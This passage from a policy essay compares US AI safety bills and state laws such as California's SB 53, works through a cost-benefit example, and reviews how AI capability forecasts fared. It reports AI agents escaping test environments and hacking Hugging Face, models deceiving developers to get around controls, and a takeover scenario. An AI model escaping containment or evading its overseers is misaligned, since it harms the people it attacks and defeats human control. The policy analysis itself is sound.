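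| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The largest developers must hire licensed outside assessors | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and must justify the finding if challenged |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who can certify themselves, assess the developer | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, puts the heaviest burden on developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that it would set up a licensing system. A developer could not release a model without satisfying the regulator, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. They add that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

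The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would divide responsibility for AI safety between the government and developers. Maloy says companies should "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the later discussion draft, government-employed evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties.

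The draft goes further than the other bills in limiting the speed of AI development. It would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to make developers set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues read this, together with a requirement for human oversight, as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This is a strong form of precaution because CAISI could slow a company down before any of its models had failed a test. Limits on capability growth would be awkward to apply because there is no agreed unit for capability. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it at once, the limits would probably not begin until mid-2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin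 almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act requires more of the government. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill as introduced let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model provisionally for 45 days. A final order lasted 90 days and required a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk," and each renewal required a new finding. If the developer challenged an order, the Secretary had to justify it.

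The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Secretary would have had to show that such a risk was present or impending, but not that anyone had died or that the disaster was more likely than not. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill, which Obernolte had not signed on to. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, leaves stronger state laws in place.

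The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let the Commerce Department block a model only by petitioning a federal court and making a detailed case that the model posed a risk. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft omits the harm of not blocking the model.

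One reason to involve a court is that an administration that can halt a company's main product on its own authority can use the power to punish companies it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the executive branch in mind. The article also describes the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research as better than those in the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording that overrides state laws. But requiring the government to win in court before acting suits dangers that build up visibly, and a biological attack may leave no sign until someone has carried it out. A short provisional order followed by a quick hearing, as in the July FRONTIER Act, lets the government act immediately and still brings the developer's case before a judge. The argument for precaution supports that kind of power better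 than it supports licensing every advanced model, because a mistaken 45-day order does comparatively little harm.

It gives still less support to a permanent ban. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level AI department. Under a permanent ban, no developer could ever meet the burden of proof, however good safety research became. A ban that expired unless Congress renewed it would address the same fear and let Congress consider new evidence.

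### Findings that would count against precaution

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that AI models are safe to release. Even 50 releases without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 6% per release, and that assumes the risk stays the same from one model to the next. People who discount a clean record are therefore partly right, although they can become impossible to persuade.

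Inspection would be a better test. If independent evaluators with full access studied several generations of frontier models and kept finding that the models gave attackers little help and stayed under their developers' control, the case for restrictions would be much weaker. Casper and colleagues should accept such a result, since their process rules are meant to produce this kind of evidence, but they do not say how many models or years would be enough. The coalition that wrote to the Senate should reconsider its position if agents escaped less often as they became more capable.

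Tokson allows that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it held back probably outweighed the harms it prevented. A licensing system that delayed valuable medicines for years and never caught a dangerous model could be evidence of this. Supporters of limits on the pace of development should drop them if fully automated AI research turned out to speed up progress only slightly, or if human supervisors could keep up with it.

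## The case for gathering evidence first and tightening rules on set conditions

People who would restrict AI now and people who would wait for proof both ask for incident reports and published test results. A third group would start with a law that requires little else but specifies in advance which findings should trigger stricter duties. People can vote for such a law whether they expect a dangerous capability next year or never, because they only have to agree on what should happen if it appears.

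### Laws that produce evidence

The approach assumes that a legislature needs stronger evidence for policies that are more drastic or harder to undo. As Casper and colleagues also argue, weak evidence is therefore a reason to delay a ban, but not to delay a requirement to publish test results.

The evidence is weaker for some harms than for others. Hardly anyone disputes that AI already helps people commit fraud and make sexual images of others without consent. In mid-2025 the evidence was only partial for AI-enabled hacking, help with biological weapons, large job losses and loss of control over AI, and experts disagreed most about these. Hacking has since become much better documented. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases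 without permission.

Before releasing a model, developers would test it and let outsiders test it too. The useful measure is uplift, which is how much a model adds to what someone could do with a search engine or a textbook. Finding nothing in two days of testing is weak evidence, so readers need to know how much time and access the testers had. To interpret a result, they also need to know whether the developer paid the testers, whether the testers were free to publish bad news, and whether the result influenced the decision to release.

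Developers would also have to explain how they manage risks. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on openness, covered 14 big developers, and most scored poorly on this. They disclosed least about what happens after release, such as how widely people use a model. Some transparency laws send information only to regulators. That makes sense for details an attacker could use, but it also keeps information from the journalists, academics and campaigners who have often discovered harm.

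Once a model is in use, companies would report incidents. A 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure could serve as a template. But nobody had settled what counts as an AI incident or who must report it, and this soon caused problems in California.

Legislators could also protect outside researchers, which would probably cost the least of all these measures. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to try to get past its safeguards, and that usually breaks the developer's terms of service. In 2024 some 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection from account bans and lawsuits when they do this in good faith.

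The process rules that Casper and colleagues list overlap with much of this, but they leave open how a government should respond to the evidence. If-then rules set part of that response in advance.

### If-then rules

An if-then rule imposes a duty only once a stated capability, event or measurement occurs. In its general form, if a model has capability X, then the developer must have protections Y in place. A Transformer article on evidence-based policy takes this form from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk.

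Suppose a model could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Under Karnofsky's proposal, its developer could release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to guard the model's files well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If no model ever reached that level, the developer would only have to write the plan and run the tests.

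Rules of this kind are common outside AI. American states pay unemployment benefits for longer when unemployment rises above a set level. This rule works because the condition is a number, the officials who calculate it have little to gain by misreporting it, and the extra payments start without a new vote. Few AI rules have any of these advantages.

Regulators have no agreed number for deciding when a model can replace a weapons expert, so whoever sets the condition has to guess which capability will matter and what signs of it to look for. A company that sets its own condition can also change it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after its agents broke out of a test environment. OpenAI was responding to a safety failure, but a company could just as easily rewrite its rules because a competitor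 had pulled ahead.

Measurement is a problem because developers run many of the tests themselves and lose money if a model fails. Transformer mentions reports that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. Even careful testers can miss a dangerous ability that a patient user later finds, so a test that finds none is weaker evidence than a test that finds one.

Once a condition is met, somebody has to act on it. A company may have to stop a model and give up billions of dollars in revenue while its rivals carry on, or an official may have to order the company to stop and defend that order in court. Even if everyone agrees that the condition has been met, the rule won't work if the person responsible would rather look for a reason to doubt the test.

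Governments can rely on voluntary promises, require companies to write and follow their own if-then rules, or write the rules themselves. Transformer's writer prefers the second option because companies under competitive pressure will break promises that nobody enforces, and a legislature that waits for a dangerous capability before drafting rules could need another two years. But the writer thinks it is too early to put particular capabilities into law, since researchers don't yet know which to look for or how to test for them.

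This is a reasonable compromise, but it lets the company choose the condition that will cost it money. A promise to act only when a model is "clearly" capable of mass murder commits the company to very little. Outside evaluators can check whether the company kept such a promise, but they can't make it stricter.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has come closest to trying the evidence-first approach in full, after rejecting a stronger bill. That bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It could also have made them liable for serious harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics feared the bill's definition of a large model would go out of date, so that the law would catch routine development and miss smaller models with worrying abilities.

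When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he called for evidence but also said the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. To reconcile the two, he asked a group of AI researchers and other experts to work out what the evidence supported.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) offered principles that it summed up as "trust but verify", without endorsing a particular bill. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the idea, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

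About three weeks later, Wiener rebuilt a narrower bill, SB 53, around the recommendations. His office announced the change on 9 July in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill that September, and its main duties began on 1 January 2026. California therefore went from a veto to a law in force in about 15 months, which is quick, and commissioned a serious review along the way. This case counts against the suspicion that calls for evidence are only a way to stall.

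Under SB 53, the biggest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, these are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The developers also may not retaliate against whistleblowers. According to the National Law Review, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Every three months, the largest must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

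California's SB 53 attracted support from people who seldom agree about regulation. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* presents disclosure as a source of information that later AI policy will need. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for not requiring approval before release, and predicts that the law's reports will help legislators write better rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

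Libertarians and safety campaigners who agree on disclosure now may disagree once the evidence comes in. A libertarian can support disclosure because they expect it to show little need for further rules, while a safety campaigner can support it because they expect the opposite. Supporting SB 53 did not require either side to say in advance what findings would justify a stricter law. The law contains if-then duties for companies, but no if-then provision for tightening the law itself.

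The law was also weak on the "verify" part of "trust but verify". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's own assessment that the law "does a little, not enough".

### New York, Illinois and the turn to audits

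Other states copied the model and tightened parts of it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety plans, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules.

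Illinois went furthest on verification. Its law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and should show whether the companies' own disclosures are accurate, which Californian officials have had little means of checking.

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms. But accounting firms depend on fees from the companies they audit, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001. AI evaluators also lack the settled standards that accountants have for what a correct set of books looks like. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*,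 reports that legislators pushing for mandatory audits are still learning about the pitfalls. California did take up the question of independence in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed a law that sets up certification for outside verifiers and standards for AI auditors.

### What the first year of SB 53 yielded

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. SB 53's supporters had hoped to collect this kind of evidence, but the law did not produce it. Constantin reports that none of the escapes triggered a duty under SB 53, and that OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily.

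SB 53's reporting rule is an if-then rule, and its condition was badly chosen. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death or injury, and nobody died when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside certain tests and only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers can argue about whether the escapes qualified. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy, says it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents were reportable.

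Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. SB 1047 would have counted some autonomous behaviour by a model as a reportable incident, so it might have covered the hack. It is much harder to say whether the bill would have prevented a hack.

Outsiders cannot yet judge the incident reports that companies did file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials' anonymised summaries begin only in January 2027, according to the law firm Kilpatrick (2025). Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and some reports would be useful to attackers. But in the law's first year, confidentiality left the public relying on what companies chose to reveal, much as it had before the law.

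Two assessments from autumn 2026 are still broadly favourable. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Several contributors to their report had helped shape California's approach, and one has since joined the office that receives the incident reports, so they know the law well but are not detached from it.

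Both assessments defend SB 53 as a beginning, and as a beginning it has done fairly well. It gave the state an office to receive reports and gave other states a text to copy. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The first year gives much less support to the claim that the law itself would reveal risks, because a voluntary admission did more to reveal them than the reporting rule did.

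### What waiting costs

An invented example shows when gathering evidence first is worthwhile. Suppose a harm would cost $1 billion each time it happened. Its chance of happening in a given year is either 0.1% or 5%, and legislators think the two are equally likely. A rule would halve the chance and cost $10 million a year. Compulsory disclosure would cost $1 million once and reveal the true chance after a year. The legislators are planning for five years.

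If the chance is 5%, the expected loss without the rule is 50 a year. The rule prevents 25 of that and costs 10, for a net gain of 15 a year. If the chance is 0.1%, the rule prevents only 0.5 and still costs 10, for a net loss of 9.5 a year. The table shows five-year totals compared with doing nothing.

| Policy | Chance is 0.1% | Chance is 5% | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for all five years, no disclosure | −47.5 | 75 | 13.75 |
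| Disclosure first, then the rule if needed | −1 | 59 | 29 |
| Both at once, with repeal if not needed | −10.5 | 74 | 31.75 |
| Both at once, but repeal fails | −48.5 | 74 | 12.75 |
| Disclosure first, but no rule can pass later | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Disclosure costs 1 here and can more than double the expected gain, but only if someone acts on the result. If a legislature learns that the danger is real and does nothing, it bears the cost of disclosure without any benefit.

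Whether to start with disclosure alone or with both measures depends on how reliably legislators revise their laws. Let *a* be the chance that they pass the rule after bad news, and *b* the chance that they repeal it after good news. Starting with disclosure alone has an expected gain of 30*a* − 1, and starting with both has an expected gain of 12.75 + 19*b*. If legislators never repeal anything, disclosure alone is the better start as long as *a* is above about 46%. If they would repeal an unnecessary rule half the time, *a* has to be above about 78%. If *a* and *b* are equal, starting with both is always better in this example.

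On these numbers, someone who trusts legislatures to correct any mistake should want the rule straight away. The case for disclosure first is strongest where rules are easy to add and hard to remove. Companies often warn that regulation only ever grows, which, if true, favours starting with disclosure. Safety advocates tend to fear that industry lobbying will block any later rule, and if they are right, waiting means no rule will be passed. The two sides can reasonably disagree about when to act, even where they agree about the risk, because they have different views of politics.

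The better choice also depends on the odds and the size of the harm. With equal odds, having the rule during the first year is worth 2.75 on average. If legislators put the chance of the more dangerous case below about 39%, having the rule that year becomes a net loss, and they would do better to wait for the disclosure even if they could repeal the rule at will. With equal odds but a harm of 10,000 instead of 1,000, a year without the rule would lose 117.5 on average, which is why people who worry about catastrophe are so reluctant to spend a year collecting information.

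The least realistic assumption is that disclosure reveals in a year whether the more dangerous case is true. Watching for the harm would not be enough, because even if it had a 5% chance of occurring each year, there would be a 77% chance of five years without it. The information has to come from tests and near misses, and disclosure under SB 53 did not capture the biggest near miss of the law's first year. If disclosure detected the more dangerous case only half the time, and legislators left the rule out whenever it detected nothing, the expected gain from disclosure first would fall from 29 to 14. That is hardly more than the gain from imposing the rule for five years without gathering evidence first. A poorly drafted reporting duty can therefore eliminate most of the advantage of waiting.

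### Whether legislatures revise their laws

California's politicians did respond to the hack. In September, Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites both AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

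The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They include compulsory independent oversight, enforceable safety standards and an emergency power to shut down dangerous models, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on legislation.

On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, make companies disclose incidents like the Hugging Face hack, and let a state agency shut models down in an emergency. Newsom has said that vetoing SB 1047 was "the right decision at the time". One could fairly say that the governor changed his view as the evidence changed,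 but also that California spent two years without powers it now wants.

Another bill introduced that day, SB 27, would limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research and could cap the speed of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports it but would not have a year earlier, because he would have feared clumsy or heavy-handed enforcement (Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*). His change of position is roughly how the evidence-first approach is supposed to work, except that nobody had written down beforehand what would justify such a bill.

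None of these bills has passed. Ordinary Californian laws take effect on the following 1 January, so a bill passed in 2027 would start about 17 months after the hack unless legislators used the faster procedure, which needs a two-thirds vote. In the worked example, the rule was in place as soon as the evidence came in. Starting it a year later would lower the figure for disclosure first from 29 to 21.5.

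An if-then rule avoids the wait for a new vote. California's legislature could have passed a law in 2025 requiring independent audits once any developer lost control of a model outside its own systems. Under that law, the audits would have begun in 2026. But the legislators would have had to foresee the right event, and the threshold they did choose suggests that they might not have.

Review clauses are weaker. Under SB 53, starting in 2027, a state department advises each year on whether the law still covers the right developers, but the advice changes nothing until legislators act on it. It may still help by giving them a date and a text to debate. However, California had already reopened the law in response to the hack by the time the first review was due.

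A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so an unnecessary rule disappears without anyone having to repeal it. If the rule in the example started at once and lapsed after a year unless renewed, the expected gain would be 1.75 + 30*a*, where *a* is now the chance of renewal after bad news. That is better than disclosure alone at every value of *a* and, if *a* is above about 37%, better than a permanent rule that nobody will repeal. Renewing a law is probably also easier than passing a new one, since officials and companies have already adjusted to the existing law.

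Sunset clauses work less neatly in practice. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress gave the 1994 ban on assault weapons a ten-year life and ordered a study of its effects. Researchers had trouble measuring any effect on gun violence, and the ban lapsed in 2004. In both cases the expiry dates forced legislators to face a decision, but evidence probably didn't settle either one. Two American laws are a small sample, and neither concerned a technology that was changing from month to month.

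Legislatures can also loosen AI rules, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems. But the EU did this for economic reasons, before anyone could tell whether the rules were needed.

A draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A three-year override is easier to defend than a permanent one, since Congress would have to revisit the question. But three years is a long time in AI, and if the override stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their laws, Congress would have less evidence to base that decision on.

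## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

A bill that suspends state AI laws for three years, or whose main duties begin after 18 months, relies on a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do by then. Forecasters have made enough checkable predictions since 2021 to give legislators a rough idea of how far to trust such forecasts. Most forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low, and those made several years ahead have been much too low. People who follow AI closely have predicted AI test scores a year ahead fairly accurately. The forecasts legislators hear about most, of when AI will match people at most work, have no track record yet.

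### How forecasters arrive at a number

In a large survey repeated since 2016, AI researchers forecast when they expect some milestone. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 50% chance by 2040. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls, so a published median date depends partly on the analysts' choices.

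Forecasting tournaments reward participants for accuracy and may have them debate before giving final answers. Forecasters can also extrapolate trends without a panel. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model completes at a given success rate, measured in hours of a human expert's time. If the horizon has been doubling every seven months, a forecaster can work out when it would reach a week. Other forecasting models project computing power and investment in the same way. A scenario is a single detailed story with dates. The whole story is very unlikely to come true, but readers can check its numbers one by one.

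Forecasts differ by method. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s, while surveyed researchers put a stricter milestone at 2047. Rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Forecasts on many other subjects have been reasonably accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

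### Several years ahead

In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 52% by 2025, but a Google model passed 50% in the middle of 2022. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt wrote that progress had been much faster than predicted. Language models went on to surprise most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

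The best evidence on forecasts of this length comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose estimates of extinction risk Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Participants also answered questions that would resolve much sooner than 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Four of those 38 questions were about AI test results. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

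| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

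The four outcomes were closely related, since a model that improves at one kind of reasoning usually improves at the others. The forecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake about the speed of AI progress than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. The superforecasters made the larger mistake, despite having the best records in other fields.

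The same participants expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts were also further off on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. So part of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from expecting more change in their own field, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

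Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that simple rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For AI test scores, however, assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts.

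In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as likely as inaccurate ones to be worried about those risks, so legislators can't use the participants' accuracy so far to decide whose view of catastrophic risk to trust.

AI researchers have not forecast well over long periods either. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, had given only a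 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Researchers who gave a median date of 2054 could still have thought 2026 was possible. As Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* points out, a forecaster who gives dates by which events are 50% likely should be too early about as often as too late. The fair test is therefore whether the early and late errors balance, and in mathematics they have been far from balanced.

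### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most came through the site's newsletter and X posts. Respondents were mostly junior, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped score the forecasts.

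| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

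This is a good record, though the forecast for FrontierMath was less impressive than it looks. Some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24%, which made 40% much easier to foresee. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

The survey's respondents forecast revenue and public opinion less accurately than test results. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached a combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion, almost double the median forecast of $16 billion. The error was partly due to the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.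 So even people who thought AI was about to transform the world underestimated its revenue and overestimated public concern.

Broader groups' forecasts have been less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to ask the same people about AI every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes this as a way to track what different groups believe and why. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts in one early round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 people working at policy think tanks. The round also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

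AI has already overtaken some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The forecast was too low, but a modest improvement can greatly raise the score on a test this small. A reader of the post noted that the set contained only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three, while the new model solved five.

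Similarly, a model nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast of time horizons before the survey had closed. In April and May 2026, METR's best measured model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that the median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster, usually the less bullish of the two, expected them by 2028.

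Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later published the results. Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most panellists made. The AI Digest's respondents had expected a score above 32% by the end of 2025. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd did better on time horizons, where the forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed to be on track. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated range, and two were much too low.

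Looking at forecasts over 18 months, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

### Forecasts that were too fast

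The heads of AI companies are the main exception in Todd's account. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* is another exception. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published this scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. It has two alternative endings, a managed slowdown and human extinction. The linguist Emily Bender called the scenario "Big Tech fan fiction".

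Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. They had expected models to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace.

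An outsider, the consultant Johannes Haus, reached a similar figure. He broke the scenario into 66 testable claims and put progress at about 70% of its projections until late 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The magazine found the forecasts of revenue, power use, data centre spending, coding and hacking largely correct, and those about society much weaker.

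This is an impressive record for a story that many readers dismissed as science fiction, but it does not make the story's ending proportionately more likely. Most of the graded claims extend trends that were already visible in 2025, whereas the ending depends on what happens after AI takes over AI research, which none of the grades cover.

Other people have also expected too much progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, under which models might have completed eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Greenblatt acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, of which five had come due by September. The one about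 Olympiad gold came true. The other four, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, overestimated progress.

The Ledger's results are compatible with Todd's. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. The Ledger also selects predictions that drew the most attention, and predictions of moderate progress seldom do. Legislators should consider both sets of results, since the people who testify before them are more likely to come from the Ledger's list than from a panel of superforecasters.

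### Why most of the errors ran one way

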